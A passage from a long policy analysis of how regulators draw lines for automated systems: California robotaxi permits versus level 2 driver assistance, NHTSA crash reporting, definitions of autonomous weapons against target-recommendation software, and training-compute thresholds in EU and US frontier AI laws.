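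A company whose vehicle meets the definition needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test it, and another to offer it to the public. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules adopted in April 2026, sets out the duties of companies that test. They must:

- show that they can pay $5 million in damages;
- use trained test drivers, unless they hold a permit for driverless testing;
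- submit a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk;
- give the state their federal crash reports;
- report miles driven, system failures, hard braking and cars stuck in traffic lanes;
- keep the sensor data from the 30 seconds before each collision for three years.

Driverless fleets must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. A company testing ordinary cars must complete 50,000 test miles before it can move from one permit to the next, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Robotaxi companies must satisfy the state's utilities commission too, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A carmaker that sells a level 2 system has none of these duties.

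### How a maker's description sets the level

Suppose two cars make the same left turn across traffic, each steering itself while a person in the driver's seat watches. One is a Tesla whose owner is using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and the other is a prototype robotaxi with a company employee at the wheel. Under California's rules, the prototype is autonomous, because having a person monitor a test vehicle does not affect whether it meets the definition. The Tesla is at level 2 and needs no permit. The difference is that Tesla tells its customers they must always supervise, while the robotaxi company intends to remove its employee eventually.

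Technology can move from a vehicle that legally counts as autonomous to one that doesn't without becoming less capable. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, but still uses Cruise's technology to improve Super Cruise, the driver assistance system in its private cars.

Tesla's advertising gave buyers a different impression of the driver's role. From May 2021 the company used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and said the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV brought a case in November 2023, and an administrative law judge found the names misleading. In a passage quoted by the Daily Dot, the judge wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably believe that a car with Full Self-Driving Capability could travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention".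 The department announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had adopted the judge's findings and that the cars "cannot now" operate as autonomous vehicles.

Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reports that Tesla could avoid a suspension of its sales licence by either dropping the name Autopilot or confirming that its cars could operate without active human monitoring. That confirmation would have almost matched the statute's definition of an autonomous vehicle, and so triggered the permit rules. Tesla dropped the name. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and that in January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate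 product in the United States and Canada.

California's law on misleading advertising therefore applied to a system that its autonomous vehicle law did not cover. But it changed only what Tesla told buyers, and did not require the company to show that its customers watch the road. Buyers have had less success suing as a group. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order allowing Californian customers to bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

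The 2026 rules let the DMV use any relevant information to decide a system's level, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage, so it depends less on the maker's own account. The definition also covers vehicles "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at levels 3 to 5, whereas California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) referred only to capability. The new wording could cover vehicles whose maker tells owners to supervise while promising that the same software will soon drive alone. The maker could answer that the rule still requires the vehicle to be capable of operating without monitoring, and that the design-goal wording is meant for prototypes.

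### Millions of cars and a few fleets

No fully autonomous vehicle was on sale to the American public in March 2026, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. People can only ride in one that a company operates. But Level 2 systems are in "millions of vehicles", according to the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator.

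The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) has the best figures for driverless cars. Thirty-six companies had permits to test with a driver, and six had received permits to test without one. Waymo, a driverless taxi service, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers. By then it was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in the state, which would take about 1,300 cars if each made 25 trips a day.

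The trigger in California's law covers a tiny share of the cars that can steer and brake by themselves. Its share of miles driven can't be calculated from official data, because no rule requires carmakers to report how far their customers drive with level 2 systems switched on.

### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA's crash-reporting order dates from 2021 and covers both driver-assistance and automated driving systems. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to companies that NHTSA names, 106 of them in May 2026. They must report certain crashes on public roads if either kind of system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

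The 30-second window covers crashes that happen just after the system shuts down, which a rule limited to crashes with the system running would miss. In October 2021, for example, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down.

| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital for treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report in five days | Report in five days |
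| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report in five days |
| Damage above $1,000 | No report | Report the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Report the next month if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

Companies that do not report face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. NHTSA can also investigate defects and order recalls at any level of automation, because federal safety law treats both driver assistance and autonomous systems as motor vehicle equipment.

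NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimated that the agency would receive 3,704 level 2 crash reports a year, which the agency found consistent with the number it receives under the current criteria. It also forecast 5,425 crashes a year at levels 3 to 5, but the Assembly's briefing counted only 927 in the twelve months before June 2026. The forecast would make automated driving look more dangerous than level 2 and the recorded figures would make it look safer, but neither comparison is sound.

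First, the table shows that the reporting thresholds differ. A driverless taxi that scrapes a parked car and does $400 of damage must appear in the data, while a level 2 car that hits another at a junction and does $20,000 of damage need not if no airbag opens, nobody goes to hospital, and no pedestrian or cyclist is hit. NHTSA used to count level 2 crashes that ended with a towed vehicle, but the 2025 amendment dropped them, so the level 2 figures are not comparable over time either.

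Companies also differ in how much they know about crashes, and the duty to report begins only when a maker receives notice of one. Robotaxi operators watch their fleets closely, but most level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some cannot send crash data to the maker. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit detailed data may report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* gives the example of Ford, which learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later and of another after a month, when federal investigators called.

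The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it. NHTSA has declined to add a mileage requirement. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a means of "apples-to-apples" comparison. The raw reports are useful for early warning, and the agency says the level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations.

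### Changes in 2026

When NHTSA sought approval in 2026 to keep collecting the reports, one commenter asked it to drop level 2 systems. The agency refused, because the technology is still developing and timely reports help safety. It also plans to turn the order, which would otherwise expire in April 2028, into a permanent regulation.

California's new rules require permit holders to keep reporting in the federal format even if the federal government withdraws the order. But only makers of level 3 to 5 vehicles hold permits, so the state would still receive reports on robotaxis, while the duty to report level 2 crashes would end.

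The April 2026 rules also require crash reports from autonomous vehicles in both testing and commercial service. The 2018 rules required them only from vehicles on a testing permit, which left out Waymo's commercial service as it grew. Companies reported crashes in commercial service to the state anyway, and the federal order required them to report those crashes to NHTSA.

The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, hours or area. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary halving of the fleet. Since July 2026 police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the rules set no penalty. The driver of a level 2 car who breaks the same law can get an ordinary ticket and a fine.

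### Whether a watching driver is a safeguard

The main argument for drawing the line above level 2 is that a level 2 car has a person who can correct the software, while a driverless taxi does not. If the software alone must notice a stopped lorry, regulators have good reason to demand evidence about the software before it reaches the road. If a driver is also watching, that driver is already subject to licensing and traffic laws. NHTSA gives a similar reason for asking for more crash reports at levels 3 to 5.

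The argument depends on the driver watching the road, and two crashes in 2024 raise doubts about whether drivers do. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed and killed three people. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) found that neither the driver nor the system braked or steered just before impact. The board concluded that overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes. It also criticised the limits of Ford's driver monitoring and the lack of federal requirements for such systems.

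Two crashes cannot show how often drivers stop paying attention, or whether BlueCruise makes them more likely to crash than ordinary driving. The driver in Philadelphia was impaired by alcohol and might have crashed in any car. Ford made the same point about alcohol in its reply to the board, Shepardson reported for Reuters. But a safeguard that depends on attention has to work with the drivers who buy the cars, and some of them will be tired, distracted or drunk.

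California's 2018 rules required anyone supervising a prototype autonomous vehicle to have special training, three years' driving experience, a nearly clean licence and no drunk-driving offence in the previous ten years. Anyone with an ordinary licence may supervise a level 2 car. Part of the difference is justified, since a prototype may fail in ways its makers have not yet seen. Still, the state checks supervisors most carefully in cars that manufacturers plan to run without them.

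Extending the legal definition of an autonomous vehicle to level 2 would bring lane-keeping systems in millions of family cars under rules written for robotaxi fleets. The board instead recommended federal performance standards for partial automation, better detection of distracted drivers, and crash recorders that automatically notify the manufacturer. Ford would have learned of its two crashes from such recorders. NHTSA, which already had three open investigations of BlueCruise, said it would review the recommendations.

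## Autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets

The US military's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether the weapon or a person picks the target. A ship's gun that chooses what to shoot at is autonomous even if a sailor is watching and can stop it. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle, by contrast, excludes cars with a supervising driver. Software that lists people or buildings for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the military definition, even if the officer spends only seconds on each one. Governments negotiating in Geneva have drawn the line in nearly the same place, and armies have used target-recommending software in several recent wars.

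### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. Engaging a target means using force against it. A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not.

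Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack.

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields it. The officials check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons that defend ships, vehicles or bases against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive it in cases of urgent military need. The directive's rules on testing, understandable controls and compliance with the law of war apply whether or not a weapon needs this review.

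Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on policy as much as on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone that can reportedly find and track targets by itself. Its maker, Anduril, said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack, so the military could treat it as semi-autonomous. The article also describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator chose.

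The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell in September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

### The Geneva text

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. Its Group of Governmental Experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons systems for about a decade. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, for instance by programming a drone to attack any radar of a given type.

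A June 2026 draft kept the same three verbs. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) calls the ability to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and their chair told delegates at a preparatory meeting that it includes a characterisation of these weapons (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

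### How target-recommendation software works

Target-recommendation software splits the work differently:

1. The software searches drone video, intercepted calls, phone locations or other intelligence for things or people that resemble known targets.
2. It puts likely matches on a list, sometimes with a score.
3. An analyst or officer accepts or rejects each one.
4. An aircraft crew, an artillery unit or a drone operator carries out the attack.

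No machine in this chain selects and attacks a target without a person in between. Under the directive, showing possible targets to an operator is a semi-autonomous function. If the software runs on a headquarters computer, the directive may not apply, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Under the Geneva text, the officer's approval is an intervention, and a list sent to a separate aircraft is probably not "functionally integrated" with the aircraft's bombs.

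| System | Who picks the target | US directive | Geneva text (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, a drone that seeks out and attacks radars | The weapon | Autonomous | Covered |
| Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles | The weapon, under supervision | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review when defending a crewed ship | Covered, unless states exclude it |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen tank | The operator | Semi-autonomous | Not covered |
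| List approved by an officer, then an air strike | Software proposes, officer approves | Semi-autonomous, or outside the directive | Not covered |

Neither text sets a minimum time for approval or specifies what the officer must know. A lawyer could argue that an officer who accepts everything has not really kept control over the decision, as the Amsterdam court found of Uber's reviewers. But unlike the drivers, who could take Uber to court, someone on a target list has no comparable way to challenge the approval.

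### What is known about its use

The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged using software to recommend targets. In November 2023 it described a system called the Gospel, which proposes targets for an analyst to check. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that in the 2021 Gaza war a machine produced 100 targets a day, and the military attacked about half of them. Before that, he said, the military had produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year.

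The account of a second system, Lavender, is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew outlet *Local Call* reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the military knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said military analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

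At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the reported error rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. However, the reports do not show how many of the 37,000 the military attacked, or whether other officers were as quick. Settling the dispute would require records of each approval, which the military has not released.

American forces have used similar tools. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, had helped find targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its suggestions. In another Bloomberg report, a targeting officer estimated being able to approve 80 targets an hour with the Pentagon's Maven software, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, but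 the estimate does not show how long approvals took in combat. Just Security reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, AI automated or advised on steps before and after weapons were fired.

### Why nobody can say which use is more common

It is also hard to tell how common autonomous weapons are. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the United States and other countries have had systems that can select and attack targets for decades, including Phalanx, the Patriot missile system and Harpy-type drones. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development". The two statements are easier to reconcile if the *Defense Primer* excludes older defensive systems.

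It is also unclear whether some drones have attacked autonomously. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described possible autonomous use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in Libya. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone was autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence has said that Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can choose and attack targets without an operator, but Russia has reason not to confirm this. In Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, by contrast, operators chose the targets, although the drones could continue to them after losing radio contact.

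No reliable count of either kind of use exists. Even with a complete record, the comparison would depend on what is counted, because one defensive gun might fire at hundreds of incoming rockets while one program proposes thousands of buildings. According to Just Security, there are no reports of American forces fielding offensive, fully autonomous weapons. If that is right, the senior review designed for such weapons has so far not covered most of the American military's AI-assisted attacks on people and buildings, because a person approved them.

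### The case for including recommendation software

Speed is the most obvious reason to extend the rules. An officer with 20 seconds cannot read the intelligence behind a name, so the approval adds little to the software's choice. The time needed depends on the target. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a tank on clear video, but not to judge whether a man's phone records make him a fighter. An officer who checks only that the target is male will miss nearly every case in which the software has picked the wrong man, however long the review takes.

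Volume matters because a military that produces 100 targets a day may approve attacks that it would never have considered when it produced 50 a year. Careful review is still possible at 100 a day, since about 13 analysts working eight-hour shifts could spend an hour on each target. The reports from Gaza suggest that the Israeli military could have spent this time but was often unwilling to, although it disputes this.

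Deference to the machine is harder to detect. The call workers in Allegheny County who resisted wrong scores had information of their own, which an officer looking at a list of recommended targets may not have. The 2025 Geneva text tells states to reduce "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, but only in weapons that meet its definition of an autonomous weapon. It therefore covers people who activate or supervise those weapons, but not an officer whose whole job is to accept or reject a computer's suggestions.

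The difference in how rules treat autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets could grow. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Under that rule a drone could not select and attack a man by itself, but software could still recommend the same man to an officer, who could order a strike on his home.

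### The case for leaving it out

The law of war already covers these attacks. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and do everything feasible to verify a target, whether the suggestion came from software or an informant. If the *+972* account is accurate, the 20-second check may well have broken the duty to verify, even without a new legal definition. The duty is hard to enforce because an investigator would need to know what the officer saw and how long the check took. A rule requiring armies to record both could help without classifying the software as a weapon.

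When software only recommends targets, there is also a human to hold responsible, because an officer approved the attack and a commander set the procedure. With an autonomous weapon, lawyers may struggle to connect a particular death to anyone's decision. The case for holding the officer responsible is convincing when the officer had the time and information to refuse. When a commander orders staff to work through hundreds of names a day, it may be more appropriate to blame the commander.

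A broader definition could also cover ordinary military work. Armies used target lists long before AI, and a rule on any software that helps compile one might apply to maps and databases. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill defines an autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The Geneva text uses "and" instead of "or". Taken literally, "or" extends the definition to a weapon whose software only identifies targets, but also to an ordinary homing missile after launch. Because the bill still refers to a "weapon system", it might miss separate planning software.

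The strongest practical argument for limiting the Geneva talks to autonomous weapons is that a broader text would be harder to agree on. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block a text. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute, even though the text covered only autonomous weapons. Adding intelligence software that major armies already use would give their governments more reason to object. Those governments have been readier to accept broad rules that do not bind them. More than fifty states have endorsed a nonbinding declaration on military AI, launched by the United States in 2023, that covers decision-support software as well as weapons.

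### The November 2026 decision

The treaty's members began meeting in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' report. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft of a binding protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

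On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference left open whether the instrument would be binding, because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed a treaty mandate. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

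States disagree more openly about what the rules should require than about which machines they should cover. Several have pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Russia sees no need for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own form of human control. Turkey, in a statement transcribed by the United Nations, called the agreed characterisation descriptive and open to later change. It also insisted that a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself.

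The 2025 draft allowed for "potential modification" of its characterisation and the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Governments that want to exempt missile defences can therefore cite the explicit wording on exclusion. A government that wanted to add target-recommendation software would have to rely on the more general wording on modification, and then persuade every other government at the talks.

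## Training-compute thresholds and the models people use

Newer laws in the European Union and three American states reserve their strictest duties for AI models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. Rules on facial recognition, hiring software, cars and weapons depend instead on what a system does when someone uses it. Critics say the training thresholds miss widely used models, as well as some that are nearly as capable as the largest. The second criticism is more serious because the laws mainly aim to prevent rare disasters.

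The laws concern general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on its training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes.

### What the thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations. The developer of a model above it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images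 or video from text.

Current EU law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities". The developer can overturn this presumption by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but the duties apply while the Commission decides. The developer cannot overturn it by arguing that its own safety measures have removed the risk. The Commission can also change the threshold, or decide on its own to put a smaller model in the strict class.

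California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and does not let developers rebut it. A developer above the threshold must publish a short report when it releases the model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

The strictest duties apply only to developers that also had revenues above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenues, in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and report to the state, usually every three months, on the risks of using their models internally.

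SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

New York and Illinois followed California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's threshold and revenue test. Only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

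| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Can a developer rebut it? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Revenue needed for the strictest duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| A distinctive duty | Reduce systemic risks | Report incidents within 15 days | Report incidents within 72 hours | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

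New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

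### Which operations count

The Commission's guidelines give two ways to estimate training compute. The first multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. A hundred thousand of them running at 40 per cent of peak perform about 3.4 × 10^24 operations a day. They would cross the EU's threshold on the third day and the American one after about a month.

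The second method suits many large language models. It multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which puts it in the EU's strict class but outside the American laws.

California and New York both count computation from the original training run, fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and "other material modifications" toward the threshold. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total crosses 10^26 in the second stage.

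The EU's list is longer. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including what they use to generate private training data with another model. If they generate 100 examples and keep ten, the compute for all 100 counts. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of any reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. An estimate may be off by 30 per cent, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 could be above 10^25.

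A company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on few duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In California and New York, it is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. A firm that uses 10^23 operations to adapt a model that took 2 × 10^26 to train would be outside all of these rules, though the original developer would not.

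### The case for compute

In 2024, AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for training-compute thresholds on the grounds that compute correlates with capability, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They proposed using compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and warned against using it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs.

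The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can be applied before a model is trained. Developers have to reserve chips before a large training run, so the EU expects them to estimate the total compute before training starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it is trained or count its users before it is released. A fixed number of operations is also easy to apply.

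Verification has worked less well in practice. Epoch AI, a research group, said in an article written with Google DeepMind staff that its training figures for some of OpenAI's best-known models were guesses, because OpenAI had not published enough information. The public has to rely on such estimates, although a regulator can demand the records.

Training compute has also become less closely correlated with capability. When legislators drafted the AI Act, initial training on large collections of text accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers have since added reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on, scored 48 per cent. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training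 added less than a tenth to the compute already used, so a rule that counts every operation equally would treat the two models as nearly the same.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation lets a small model learn from a large one. In one common method, the developer:

1. trains a large "teacher" model;
2. runs the teacher on many examples and records its outputs;
3. trains a smaller "student" to reproduce those outputs.

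A distilled model can be much more capable than its own training would suggest. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Distillation is increasingly standard at leading companies because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, distilled the small and mid-sized versions of Llama 4 from a larger model called Behemoth.

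Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses another 3 × 10^24 to generate private training data with it, and trains a student model on that data with 4 × 10^24.

| Operations | Amount | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4 × 10^24 | Count | Count |
| Writing the private data | 3 × 10^24 | Count | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10^26 | Do not count | Not mentioned |
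| Student's total | | 7 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 or 7 × 10^24 |
| Threshold | | 10^25 | 10^26 |

The student falls below every threshold, although it would not exist without a training run that used twice the compute of the American threshold. A state attorney general could argue that the student is a "material modification" of the teacher, so the teacher's compute would count too. That argument might work for a student made by cutting parts out of the teacher, but it is strained for one that starts from fresh parameters.

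The EU guidelines count anything a developer does to a model after its large initial training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and they list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A company that distils its own teacher model might therefore have to treat the student as the same model, with the same duties. But the guidelines state that the teacher's training need not count, even if the teacher and the student are the same model. The two passages are easiest to reconcile if a student with its own large training run counts as a new model and a trimmed copy of the teacher does not.

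New York had tried to close this gap. A 2025 New York State Senate print of the bill defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or a model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model. The student in the table would have met the second definition.

The March 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause. Hochul had objected that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The clause was vague because it applied to a student model with capabilities "similar or equivalent" to the teacher's without explaining how to measure similarity.

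The clause would also have covered fewer companies than its wording suggests, because the bill's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that cheaply distilled another company's model would have made a frontier model but owed no duties for it. The clause would have mattered mostly for companies that train the largest models and sell smaller ones derived from them.

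Those companies still have some duties. If the company in the example keeps its teacher in-house, California's law does not require a public report on the teacher, because the company has not released it. But if its revenue is above $500 million, its safety framework must cover the teacher, and it must send the state summaries of the risks of using the teacher internally. Neither duty covers the student, the model its customers use.

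### Trading training for longer answers

A trained model also uses computation, known as inference compute, each time it answers. Reasoning models can use much more of it by writing out long chains of intermediate steps or trying several solutions. A developer can therefore sometimes train a smaller model and have it use more inference compute on each answer.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tried to estimate how much extra inference makes up for less training compute. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which does not match those token counts, and cites an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of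 10 to 100 times.

Replacing a 10^26 run with a 10^24 run cuts training compute by two factors of ten, so the multiplier applies twice. The table shows how long the smaller model's answer would be if the larger model needed 10,000 tokens.

| Cost of each tenfold saving in training | Multiplier for a hundredfold saving | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many tokens | 100 | 1 million |
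| 14 times (from the token counts) | About 200 | About 2 million |
| 25 times (1.4 orders of magnitude) | About 630 | About 6.3 million |
| 100 times | 10,000 | 100 million |

The smaller model would be far below both the EU and the American thresholds. But the table extrapolates beyond the evidence, because the measured example covers only one factor of ten on one test. Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute do better at any given number of tokens. So for some tasks, a 10^24 model might not catch up however long it worked.

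The trade also works less well on difficult tasks. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more per token.

Whether the trade reduces total compute depends on how many answers someone needs. Suppose the larger model uses 10^16 operations for each answer, and the smaller one uses 200 times as many. Training the smaller model saves about 10^26 operations, but its longer answers use up that saving after about 50 million. If the smaller model used only a tenth as many operations per token, which is plausible for a model that size, the saving would last for about 500 million answers.

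A popular chatbot could reach either number quickly, so its owner has good reason to train a large model, or distil one, instead of relying on long answers. Someone who needs only a few thousand answers would save almost the whole cost of the larger training run. The loophole is therefore most attractive to someone with a few difficult questions, who could be a researcher or a person planning an attack.

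Inference can also improve the next model. A developer can have a model work for a long time on hard problems, keep the best solutions and train a successor on them. The EU's rule on private training data counts the compute used to produce those solutions, but the American definitions do not mention it. Ruiloba Portilla found that developers had made it cheaper to prepare for this cycle, but could not tell from public data whether any had completed it.

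### Which models are above each line

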